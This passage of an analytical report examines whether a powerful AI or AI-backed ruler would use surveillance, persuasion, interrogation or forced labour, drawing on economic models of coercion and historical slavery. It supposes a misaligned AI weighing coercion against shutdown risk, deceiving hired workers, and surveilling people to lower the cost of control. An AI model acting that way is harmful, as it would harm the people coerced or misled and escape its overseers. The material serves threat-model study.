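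In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) also studied China and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest and then had less unrest. The study covered 9,267 incidents of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. But a fall in unrest doesn't show how much violence the government used. People may have stayed at home because the cameras made them cautious, or because the police had used the cameras to find and arrest the organisers.

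Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that people who know the state is watching them follow the rules without direct coercion, because they regulate their own behaviour and watch each other. They also think this effect fades as people get used to surveillance and learn what they can get away with. A ruler might then have to punish somebody occasionally to remind people that surveillance has consequences.

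*The Digital Dictators* (2020), by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, reports that dictatorships which stepped up digital repression also tended to step up torture and killing. This counts against the idea that surveillance makes violence unnecessary, though it doesn't prove that surveillance causes torture, because a frightened regime may do more of both.

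Persuasion might be a better replacement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy before and after a text chat with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them. A control group chatted about something unrelated. The table gives the average increase in agreement, in percentage points above the control group.

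| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but none of them reliably beat the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting that position, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

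The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its messages averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart, so a dictator's propaganda system wouldn't need to be accurate to persuade people.

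In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the professional canvassers by about 7 pence. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said, though the stakes were small.

The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A ruler could deal with this by having an AI talk to everybody every week, and unlike the researchers, he could also control what else people heard. But the participants were paid volunteers discussing ordinary policy questions with a stranger, and it is much easier to change someone's mind about a tax than to persuade her to support a ruler who imprisoned her brother.

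This research as a whole suggests that a ruler who cares only about power would persuade or monitor most people and use violence on the few whom neither could control. Such a ruler might have fewer victims than Stalin did, but could have more than a weaker dictator who has to keep everybody reasonably content because he doesn't know whom to arrest.

### Interrogation

Rulers also hurt prisoners to make them talk, though people dispute how often this works. In 2014 the United States Senate's intelligence committee published a study of the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) harsh interrogations after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The committee reported that seven of the 39 prisoners known to have gone through them produced no intelligence in CIA custody, and that several others made things up. The CIA replied that the programme had produced useful intelligence, but said that nobody could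 know whether other methods would have obtained it.

Extreme stress can also damage the memories an interrogator wants. Charles Morgan and colleagues (2004) studied about 500 American military personnel who went through mock captivity during training. About 62% later picked their interrogator correctly out of a live line-up after a low-stress interrogation, compared with about 30% after a high-stress one.

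The political scientist Ron Hassner found better results from torture in the records of the Spanish Inquisition. In *The Cost of Torture* (2020), he reports that tortured prisoners often gave information that matched what other witnesses said freely. But the inquisitors worked slowly, already had a great deal of evidence, and checked confessions before trusting them. Hassner doubts that hurried interrogators without such a system could get the same results.

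His findings suggest that surveillance could make coerced answers more reliable. Let *k* be the share of prisoners who know the secret, *t* the chance that someone who knows it reveals it under pressure, and *f* the chance that someone who doesn't know it invents an answer. Assuming that those who know either tell the truth or stay silent, the chance that an answer is true is

$$\frac{kt}{kt+(1-k)f}.$$

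If 10% of the prisoners know the secret, 60% of those who know it reveal it, and 50% of those who don't know it make up an answer, only about 12% of the answers are true. If surveillance lets the police arrest a smaller group, 75% of whom know the secret, about 78% of the answers are true at the same rates. An AI that could check each answer immediately would also make the false ones less of a problem.

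But a state that already knows from surveillance who the conspirators are, where they have been and what they have written has far fewer secrets worth extracting. Surveillance also makes the remaining secrets easier to extract. These would be things people keep only in their heads, such as a memorised password or a plan they have never discussed near a phone.

For these, an interrogator could still use patience and conversation. Laurence Alison and colleagues (2013) analysed police interviews with terrorism suspects in Britain and found that building rapport produced more useful information than tough tactics did. An AI that out-argues world-champion debaters might be good at this, although no one has shown that its skill would work on a prisoner determined to say nothing. Even if it did, the AI would only remove the need for cruelty to get information. It would make no difference to an interrogator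 who wanted a false confession or was using the questions as an excuse for cruelty.

### When decent treatment is cheap

The most hopeful reply is that a ruler with advanced AI would be so rich that treating people well would cost him almost nothing. Giving 8 billion people $10,000 a year each would cost $80 trillion, which is most of what the world economy produces today. In an economy a hundred times larger, it would be less than 1%. A callous or narcissistic ruler might pay that much to be popular or adored. This resembles Christiano's argument that an AI might spare humanity because it had a very slight preference for keeping people alive.

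The reply is strongest for a ruler with no rivals. Drago and Laine point out that competing governments might feel unable to spare the money, because a country that gave its AI profits to its citizens could fall behind one that spent them on more AI. Even without competition, a ruler has to want to spend the money on citizens. Equatorial Guinea could have afforded to save far more of its children, as Oman did with about the same resource income per person.

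Being rich doesn't help people whom the ruler wants to suffer. The earlier formula for an AI's score shows why, if the ruler gives each person's welfare its own weight:

$$U = G + w_1H_1 + w_2H_2 + \dots + w_nH_n.$$

Here *G* is everything else he wants. The weight *w* might be slightly above zero for a supporter and well below zero for an enemy. As he gets richer, he has to give up less of *G* to look after his supporters or torment his enemies. He could give nearly everyone a comfortable life and keep 10,000 people in misery without noticing what he gave up for either.

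The number of victims would then depend on whom he regarded as an enemy. His enemies might be a few former colleagues or everyone of a particular religion.

Until now, such arrangements have usually ended or softened when the ruler died. Stalin's successors began releasing prisoners from his camps within weeks of his death in 1953. Althaus and Baumann worry that advanced technology could let a dictator live forever, with an obedient AI to protect him from anyone who might try to replace him.

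## Whether a powerful AI would need human workers

Thompson's argument about taxes, Salib and Goldstein's about billions of small deals, and the argument that a dictator depends on his police all hold only if people can do something useful for whoever is stronger. The same is true of forced labour, since nobody would pay guards to oversee worthless work. People who hope an AI will trade with us and people who fear it will enslave us therefore both assume that human labour would be worth having.

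### Comparative advantage

The standard argument for this premise is two centuries old. The economist David Ricardo imagined that Portugal could make both cloth and wine with less labour than England. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* recounts that Portugal needed 170 hours in total to make one unit of each, while England needed 220. Both countries still saved labour by specialising and trading. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner does, and even a producer that is worse at making everything has a comparative advantage in something.

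*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* applies this to an AI far more efficient than a person, measuring the energy each uses in joules.

| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The AI could make four hamburgers with the energy it uses to make one cat video, while a person could make only one with the energy he uses to make a video. If he sells the AI a video for two hamburgers, he spends 10,000 joules making the video instead of 20,000 making the hamburgers himself. The AI spends 10 joules making the hamburgers instead of 20 making the video. Both save energy, even though the AI is at least 500 times as efficient at either job.

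Any price between one and four hamburgers would leave both better off. But according to an article on AI at the economics website Econlib, comparative advantage doesn't determine how they divide the gains. If the AI could hold the price to just over one hamburger, the person would do barely better than by cooking for himself.

A bigger problem is that the AI could take the person's 10,000 joules. Trading with him saves it 10 joules, but taking his energy would let it make 500 cat videos. Comparative advantage shows that trading with people is better for the AI than leaving them alone, so *V*(pay) is greater than *V*(ignore). It doesn't establish whether replacing or robbing them would be better still.

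It doesn't guarantee a living wage either. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark observes that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed.

### Trading with ants

*We Don't Trade with Ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that we would trade with ants if we could communicate with them. People often cite the fact that we don't as a reason to doubt that an AI would trade with us. Grace replies that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue into cracks and chasing away other insects. She guesses that a colony of a million ants would work for about $5 of food a day and could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. We couldn't get this work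 by stealing from the ants, who own almost nothing. On her account, we don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay for it, whereas an AI could easily tell us.

This is a good answer to the view that the strong never have a use for the weak. But one of the bargains Grace would offer the ants, that we won't slaughter them if they leave the house, is a threat. A reader similarly objected that we would plausibly tell the ants to do the work or die. At present we can't hire or coerce ants because we can't talk to them. Being able to talk to an AI would make people more useful to it as employees, but also easier to coerce.

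Another reader listed four conditions for trading with ants. We would have to be able to communicate with them easily, they would have to keep their bargains, there would have to be some task they could do reliably, and we would have to lack any technology that did it for less. That technology could even be ants bred to eat less and accept a smaller share of the gains. Humans trading with an AI might meet the first three conditions but fail the fourth. Grace concedes that AIs will probably be able to do everything people do at some point, whereas ants can still do things that we can't. But she expects people to remain useful for some niche tasks for a while.

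A third reader noted that people already communicate with many animals but rarely trade with them. People bred wolves into dogs, which work for food. They don't hire chimpanzees, because no service a chimpanzee could offer is worth more than $20,000 a year plus the risk that it will attack its employer. An AI would have to consider the same risk with people, who are much better than chimpanzees at planning an attack.

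### What people would earn

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect the comparison with ants to a recent model of wages. Even a superintelligence has opportunity costs, because computers doing a person's job can't do something else at the same time.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what this implies for pay. He assumes that machines can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, is work that must expand for the economy to keep growing. The rest is supplementary work, which might include hospitality and the arts. In the long run, machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work, often alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

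It would eventually be worth spending computing power even on the bottleneck jobs that Ricardo's argument might seem to reserve for people, however inefficiently the machines did them. The number of people is roughly fixed while the machines' output keeps growing, so any essential job left to people would come to limit all other production.

In this economy a worker's wage cannot stay above

$$A \times \text{CEU}.$$

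CEU stands for compute-equivalent units, the computing needed to do the work instead, and *A* is the output added by one more unit. Suppose replacing an accountant for an hour takes 10 units, each of which could produce $3 of other output. If she asks for $35 an hour, her employer will use computers. If she asks for $20, a rival will offer her more, because hiring her frees computing worth $30. Her pay therefore settles at about $30. In supplementary jobs still done by people, pay is below the cap, because otherwise they would be worth automating.

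So wages don't fall to zero just because machines can do everything, but they stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards nothing. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then supply at most about one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

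Restrepo claims that much of today's work may never be automated. Fortune (2026) overstated this by describing the paper as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough.

Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as they were before machines could do all work. People could always set up a zone without AI and go on living as they do now, so they wouldn't have to accept less. That zone is what this report calls their outside option. Some workers could still lose a great deal, because the result covers only total wages. It also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is scarce as well, people in the zone would have to compete with the machines for it, though Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply. His model also assumes competitive markets in which everyone is free to take the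 best offer. An AI that owned the land, or stopped people from leaving, could pay them much less.

The cap on wages is also a cap on what forced labour is worth. Let *m* be the daily cost of keeping a worker alive and *g* the daily cost of guards, escapes and sabotage. If a forced worker does as much as a paid one, which is doubtful, then forcing him is cheaper than paying him only if

$$\text{pay} > m + g.$$

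Suppose *m* is $10 and *g* is $15, so enslaving a worker costs $25 a day. If an electrician earns $200 a day because no machine can do his job, enslaving him saves $175 a day. If a machine can do the same work for $11 a day, enslaving him costs $14 a day more than using the machine. An AI would therefore have most to gain from forced labour when human work is scarce and expensive, and nothing to gain once machines are cheap enough. This would remain true even if people were poor enough to work for very low wages, because a slave also has to be fed.

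This is one economist's model, not a consensus forecast. It is probably a better guide to the eventual limit than to the years before it, when computers can do most office work but there are too few machines to do the physical work.

### Short of hands

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to master mental work before physical work. Documents and screen recordings provide plenty of data on office tasks, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. An AI developer can also run millions of copies of a new system as soon as it is trained, but building millions of robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

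Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect a period in which AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them as they worked. It could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better workers would double physical output, better-run organisations would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together these would multiply output by twelve, which they round down to about ten.

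They call their work a rough research note, and they are optimistic about how quickly an accountant could learn to weld. They also warn that the higher output might leave people less free. An AI that advised a welder through cameras would also see when he was working slowly or talking to his colleagues about a strike. That would lower *g*, so surveillance installed to help workers could make it easier to coerce them.

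Robots are already fairly cheap. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500 and that Tesla aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. If a $30,000 robot could work around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour, it would save $720 a day and pay for itself in six weeks. If it lasted three years, it would cost a little over $1.10 an hour before electricity and repairs, or about $11 for a ten-hour day. Robot-made goods would get cheaper, so a person competing with robots might still live tolerably on low pay, unless food or housing stayed expensive.

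These robots can't yet do most human jobs, and very few exist. Davidson and Hadshar found that manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total by 2025, and Binder estimates that almost no autonomous robots are currently being made. If an AI capable of controlling them well arrived tomorrow, buyers would compete for the few available and push prices far above $30,000. Human labor would stay valuable until production caught up. Binder thinks the boom could plausibly draw more people into factories.

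Higher demand for workers doesn't necessarily mean higher pay. Davidson and Hadshar say that wages for physical work might rise, but are less sure of this if many office workers enter the same trades. People who have just lost their jobs and savings will accept low pay without being threatened, so an AI could hire them cheaply and would have less to gain from coercion. It would have a stronger reason to coerce people with rare skills, such as the engineers who repair chip-making machines. In Restrepo's model, workers whose jobs machines can't yet do also earn large wage premiums temporarily.

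### AIs that hire people

AI agents can already hire people through RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 that lets them post tasks, choose workers and pay them. According to Semafor, it had more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention detected that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

It's hard to tell how much work the site provides. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026) reports that it connects hundreds of thousands of people with AI agents. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, cites an earlier claim of more than 70,000 registered workers but says researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. The company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator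 mentions live deployments, including an AI-managed laundromat, but calls them experiments. The company also has an interest in making them sound important.

Landes describes one failure in which a $40 job collecting a package from a post office attracted 30 applicants, but nobody completed it. The agent's problem was getting the job done. It had already found people willing to do it, so a threat would have been pointless.

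Hiring people can also be safer for an AI than frightening them, because a paid worker who doesn't know what his employer is planning has no particular reason to resist. Semafor notes that safety activists have long worried about AIs paying people to do dangerous things for them. No legal system recognises the AI doing the hiring as a person, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), so the law may offer little protection. But a misaligned AI that used people this way would be deceiving them without making them suffer.

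### How long the opportunity would last

Forced labour would make most sense after an AI is strong enough to control people but before it has enough robots to replace them. Davidson and Hadshar's estimates give a rough idea of how long a robot shortage might last. They suggest that a robot could do the work of six people, because it would work day and night and AI would direct it well. If the AI needs 200 million robots, enough to replace 1.2 billion people, and starts with 100,000, the number of robots has to double eleven times. In the main text of their note, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the first doubling would take about a year, though in the appendix they also say "a few years". They expect doublings to get faster as factories gain experience. If robots improve at the same rate as the economy as a whole, the doubling time will halve after every three doublings.

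| Length of first doubling | If doublings don't get faster | If the time halves after every three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 years | 5.5 years |
| 2 years | 22 years | 11 years |

The target of 200 million is invented, but a target twice as large would add only one more doubling. The shortage could also end sooner. Car factories could switch to making robots, and Binder expects production to reach tens of millions of units within a few years. The more AI-directed workers produced, the sooner the AI could replace them, so workers who realised this would have a reason to work slowly.

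A powerful AI would depend on people for longer if machine tools were scarce, robots were restricted or a war destroyed factories. A few jobs that remained hard to automate would also prolong this dependence, though Binder argues that they would matter less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. The people who could do the remaining work would be especially valuable to the AI.

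Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in this build-out. One possible advantage is that such a state could order people to work in robot factories without outbidding other employers. The AI's operators could then have a use for forced labour even if the AI had no goals of its own.

An AI that needs human workers also gives them ways to sabotage it. For example, they could cut the power lines they are supposed to repair, or build faulty robots. A reader of Grace's post guessed that between 0.1% and 20% of people would try to sabotage an AI that told them to leave or die. If 10,000 technicians kept an AI running and only 1% of them would try this, 100 saboteurs would have access to its equipment.

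An AI that coerced workers would benefit only until the robot shortage ended, but it would risk a shutdown that could be permanent. Suppose it values everything it could achieve after the shortage at 1,000, and forced labour during the shortage would add 20. Then coercion is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a shutdown by less than 2 percentage points. An AI with that much to lose would usually prefer to pay people or deceive them.

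Coercion could be worth a larger risk if it ended the shortage sooner. If each year of depending on people carried a 5% chance of being shut down anyway, and forced labour would save a year, the AI could accept up to about 7 percentage points of extra risk. But higher wages might save the same year by attracting more workers, without turning them against the AI.

The most dangerous case may be an AI that can defeat governments before it can do ordinary physical work cheaply. Another of Grace's readers suggested that this could happen if the AI gained a decisive advantage through one specialised skill. The AI might need human workers for years, and nobody outside could easily rescue them or punish it for mistreating them. But it would still have to let them into its power stations, where they could do damage.

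## Whether pain gets more work out of people

The comparison between forced and paid labour in the last section assumed that a forced worker gets as much done as a paid one. If coercion made an electrician do half as much, an AI would gain much less by enslaving him than it saved in wages. If coercion doubled his output, slavery could be profitable even where wages were low.

Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, gives a reason to think force can get more work out of people than pay does. A free man often turns down the extra money he could earn by working at an exhausting pace, because he also values rest and a bearable job. A slave's owner gains nothing from the slave's rest beyond what keeps the slave fit for work, so he sets a harder pace. Barzel compares starving slaves to leaving a truck's tank empty, since the owner has to feed them more if they are to work harder.

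Barzel cites an estimate by the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman that slave farms in the American South were 28% more efficient than free southern farms, meaning they produced more from the same land, labour and equipment. Other historians dispute the figure, but there is further evidence that owners could impose a pace that free people refused. In British Guiana, planters under slavery timed the work so closely that they grew two full sugar crops a year, and after emancipation they gradually had to go back to one. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that freed people in the American South worked 28% to 37% less per head than they had as slaves.

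Force can get people to work harder than they would choose to. Whether this is profitable depends on what the force costs and whether the employer mainly needs hard work.

### Nowhere better to go

Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, asks when an employer would rationally use pain. He uses a principal-agent model, in which the employer can't fully observe a worker's effort but can reward good results, punish bad ones, or do both. Workers with worse alternatives will put up with more pain before they leave, so an employer has to rely on money to motivate those with decent alternatives. Chwe uses this to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child labourers but not adults.

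In Chwe's model the employer can't change how good the worker's alternatives are. Real slaveholders could, by sending patrols after anyone who ran away. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, build this into their model. They write the worker's outside option as *ū* and let the employer spend money on "guns", a term that also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. These reduce what she gets by refusing the job from *ū* to *ū* − *g*. (In the last section *g* was the daily cost of guards. Here it is the harm a worker can expect if she refuses.)

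A job either succeeds and produces output worth *Px*, or fails and produces nothing. The worker's effort, *a*, is the chance of success, and it costs her *c*(*a*). The employer sets a wage *w* and a punishment *p* for each result, with *h* marking success and *l* marking failure. He wants to maximise

$$a(Px-w_h)-(1-a)w_l-\eta\chi(g),$$

where the last term is the cost of the guns. The worker must prefer taking the job to refusing it:

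$$a(w_h-p_h)+(1-a)(w_l-p_l)-c(a)\ge \bar u-g.$$

She must also find it in her own interest to supply the effort he wants, which means that *a* has to be the value of *ã* that maximises

$$\tilde a(w_h-p_h)+(1-\tilde a)(w_l-p_l)-c(\tilde a).$$

Neither wages nor punishments can be negative. The worker has no savings, so the employer can't fine her for failing, and that makes pain useful to him.

### What a threat saves

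Suppose the worker can either try or not, and trying lowers her payoff by 2. The job succeeds with probability 0.8 if she tries and 0.2 if she doesn't. The employer loses nothing by punishing her, and her payoff is 0 if she turns the job down.

If the employer uses only rewards, trying raises the worker's chance of getting the bonus by 0.6. The bonus must therefore be at least 2/0.6, or 3.33, to make the effort worthwhile. If he offers that minimum, he pays it 80% of the time, so his expected wage bill is 2.67. She is 0.67 better off than if she had stayed at home.

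If the employer can punish the worker, he can create the 3.33 gap between her payoffs for success and failure with a smaller bonus and a penalty. He pays her 2.67 if she succeeds and inflicts a harm of 0.67 if she fails. She tries just as hard, but she is now no better off than if she had stayed home, and his expected wage bill falls to 2.13. If he can also leave her 2 worse off for refusing the job, she will accept still worse terms.

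| | Pay for success | Harm for failure | Expected wages | Worker's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 3.33 | 0 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Punishment, *g* = 0 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 2.13 | 0 |
| Punishment, *g* = 2 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.53 | −2 |

In the bottom row the worker tries every time and still suffers the punishment one time in five, because the employer can't tell bad luck from idleness.

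Punishment saves the employer nothing once *ū* − *g* is above 0.67. He already has to pay the worker more than the incentive requires just to keep her, and if he punished her, he would have to raise her pay further to make up for it. A person who has good alternatives and can't be stopped from leaving is therefore fairly safe from this kind of cruelty, however little her employer cares about her.

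The wage bill of 0.53 leaves out the cost of the guns. Each extra unit of *g* lets the employer cut the bonus by one unit, which saves him 0.8 on average. If guns cost 0.2*g*², he will stop at a *g* of 2, beyond which more guns would cost more than they saved. He spends 0.8 on guns and saves 1.6 in wages, for a net gain of 0.8, while the worker is 2 worse off.

This is why Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that coercion always lowers total welfare in their model, even though it raises effort. Part of what the worker loses goes to the employer as lower wages. The rest is spending on guns and pain, which benefit nobody. But an AI that gave no weight to human welfare would count only its own gain of 0.8. In principle, the worker could buy her freedom for, say, 1, which would leave both better off. But she has no money, and her owner may not trust her to pay after he frees her.

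Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer. Such an employer wants more effort, and harder work succeeds more often, so he would have to pay bonuses more often. Threats that reduce the bonus therefore become more valuable to him. In an ordinary job, some of the gains from a better-run firm tend to reach its workers. If an AI could make each captive worker ten times as productive by organising the work better, the model suggests that the AI would coerce them more.

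Labour shortages can increase or reduce coercion. They raise the price of what workers produce, which makes forcing them to work more profitable, but they can also give workers better alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the second effect was stronger in Western Europe after the Black Death, when serfs could leave for the towns. In Eastern Europe, where towns were fewer and weaker and Western buyers wanted grain, serfdom increased as populations fell. A shortage of robots would make human labour valuable in the same way. Workers could benefit if rival employers remained, but if one AI controlled every place they could go, they would be closer to the position of the Eastern serfs.

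### Effort and care

In the model, work is a single quantity, but an employer may care more about how well someone works than how hard. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, Fenoaltea (1984) distinguishes effort-intensive work, such as hauling rocks, from care-intensive work, such as tending vines. He argues that supervision and pain suit effort-intensive work, while ordinary rewards suit care-intensive work.

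Part of Fenoaltea's explanation is that fear and anger rouse people, which can help them lift something heavy but makes them worse at tasks that need thought. He cites a claim that no more than 20–25% of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles, though military historians have since questioned where that figure came from. Resentful workers can also damage valuable property. Fenoaltea estimates that the equipment, animals, buildings and other assets that slaves on an American plantation could damage were worth about $200 per slave, a quarter of the average slave's price. In a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements that one worker tended cost about five times as much as he did. Even if he had four dependents, that was about the price of an ordinary slave for each of the five people.

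His historical cases mostly fit. In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers did the carrying and grinding, while the skilled men who cut the ore were all free. Even galley slaves were less typical than they seem, because the best arrangement of oars needed skilled rowers. In the Colombian Chocó, slaves did the careful work of washing gold out of gravel, and their owners freed them unusually often.

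Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer another explanation for the same pattern. A coerced worker who becomes more useful to her owner gives him a reason to coerce her more. She will therefore avoid learning skills useful only to him, and may even sabotage his equipment, but she has good reason to learn skills that would help her elsewhere.

If fear itself makes people careless, a powerful AI won't get better work by watching them more closely, and may get worse. If the problem is that workers hide what they know or secretly damage things, better surveillance could solve much of it. Both explanations count against coercing the people who would be most valuable during a robot shortage, such as the engineers who repair chip-making machines, because a frightened engineer could ruin a machine worth millions, by accident or on purpose. Fear interferes less with simple work such as carrying sacks.

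### Whipping and cotton

The best-known dispute about whether pain raises output concerns American cotton. Baptist (2015) argues in *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* that intense coercion drove a 400% rise in the efficiency of cotton picking between 1800 and 1860. He told HistoryNet that overseers weighed each person's cotton daily, whipped those who missed their quotas, and often raised the quotas of those who met them. The pickers had to work out for themselves how to move faster. His 2014 book, quoted in CW Memory's *What Historians Missed about the Baptist Kerfuffle* (2014), describes this as using measurement "to calibrate torture".

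Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, agree that picking improved. Using 704,800 daily observations of 6,200 enslaved people on 142 plantations, they found that the average amount one person picked in a day quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. (That is an increase of 300%, so Baptist's 400% seems to be a loose way of saying fourfold.) But they credit most of the increase to new varieties of cotton. They cite an earlier estimate that daily picking rose from 50 or 60 pounds to between 125 and 150 when the Petit Gulf variety arrived in the late 1820s.

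Planters already had whips in 1801, so whipping can explain the growth only if they kept getting better at using it. Baptist thinks they did, by weighing the cotton and raising the quotas. In the pseudonymous blog post *Baptism by Blood Cotton*, Pseudoerasmus (2014) raises two objections. By the 1850s many slaves were picking far less than the average, which is odd if planters widely used the whip as a tool of scientific management. And Caribbean sugar plantations, which drove their gangs very harshly, seem to have had little or no growth in output per worker before 1800. In *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism*, Olmstead and Rhode (2018) accuse Baptist and two other historians of mishandling evidence.

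Olmstead and Rhode have the better explanation of the growth, but the whip may still have had an effect, because better seed can't explain why people kept up a pace they would have refused if they were free. Coercion could have kept effort high throughout while new seed made each hour of work more productive.

Baptist's account also shows a weakness of quotas. If meeting a quota leads to a higher one, a sensible picker will hide how fast she can pick. The overseer can use more pain, but he still won't know how much cotton to demand.

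### Courts in place of whips

Employers can also coerce people mainly by stopping them from leaving. Until 1875, a British worker who broke his employment contract committed a crime. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013) found in *Coercive Contract Enforcement* that prosecutions rose when demand rose in the textile, iron and coal industries. In a boom, workers could find better pay elsewhere, just when their employers most wanted to keep them. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties where prosecutions had been more common.

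This fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's prediction that higher prices lead to more coercion, but the evidence is less solid than it first looked. In *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) reproduced the original tables and then tried other reasonable methods. The results held up in 50% of their checks. The results were weaker when they compared these prosecutions with prosecutions for other crimes, and when they allowed each region to have its own good and bad years.

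The British case suggests that the threat of punishment kept wages down by making people stay in their jobs, but it doesn't show whether fear made anyone work harder. An AI that controlled the courts could keep wages down in the same way without hurting many people.

### Abducted children

In *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion*, Beber and Blattman (2013) studied the Lord's Resistance Army as an employer that could not rely on courts. This rebel group in northern Uganda abducted an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 young people. A rebel leader can't easily control what happens to recruits after they escape, so the paper's model focuses on punishment inside the group.

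Children are usually worse fighters than adults. In the model, a leader prefers them only if he can either get them to adopt his aims, so that they need less pressure, or if they have, or believe they have, worse alternatives. Both effects are stronger when punishment is easy. If the leader can convince a child that the army will kill her when she goes home, he doesn't need to destroy her alternatives. Blattman writes that groups without a state have to control "the mind", while groups that control a state can make leaving miserable.

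Beber and Blattman surveyed 688 former abductees. Only 5% of the men said they had ever received a reward. Of all the former abductees, 12% said the rebels had forced them to harm their own families, which made it harder to go home, and 31% said they had felt allegiance to the group at some point.

This was a wasteful way to build an army. The average abduction lasted about nine months, only 19% of the men said they had become dependable fighters, and about 82% of all abductees eventually escaped. The survey couldn't include people who died in captivity, whose experiences may have been worse. But abducting people took few resources, so the rebels could replace those who ran away. A strategy that wastes most of its victims can still benefit the people using it if they don't bear the losses. Beber and Blattman's *The Industrial Organization of Rebellion*, an earlier version of the work, also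 predicts more forced recruitment when supervision takes few resources.

### Camps and compounds

The Soviet labour camps, known as the Gulag, had plenty of guards and the backing of a state, but still had trouble getting people to work. The camps gave prisoners more bread if they met their targets and less if they didn't. This was a strong incentive, but a prisoner who missed a target grew weaker on less food and was then more likely to miss the next one.

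Leonid Borodkin and Simon Ertz showed in 2005 how much the Gulag came to depend on rewards. In the 1930s prisoners could shorten their sentences by working well. Stalin ended this in 1939, partly because it meant releasing the best workers first. The camps turned to other incentives, such as cash bonuses. They brought back sentence reductions in some places after the war and introduced regular wages in 1950. Imprisoned engineers who designed aircraft and rockets got better food and living conditions than ordinary prisoners, and some could hope for release. Their work needed care, and the state used privileges as well as fear to get it. Soviet leaders also had political reasons for holding millions of people in the camps, so the size of the Gulag isn't evidence that it was profitable.

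A modern case fits Fenoaltea's distinction less well. Criminal gangs in Southeast Asia hold people in guarded compounds and force them to defraud strangers online. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be in this position. It reported that many were well educated and spoke several languages, and that gangs beat or tortured people and sold them between compounds. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated losses from online fraud in East and Southeast Asia in 2023 at $18 billion to $37 billion, though not all of that came from forced labour.

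Winning a stranger's trust over several weeks takes care, so pain should be a poor way to motivate it if Fenoaltea's argument is right. But the workers type every message on the gang's equipment, and the gang can see how much money each of them brings in. The gang also needs only a few of its many attempts to succeed, so careless work harms it much less than it would harm a vineyard owner.

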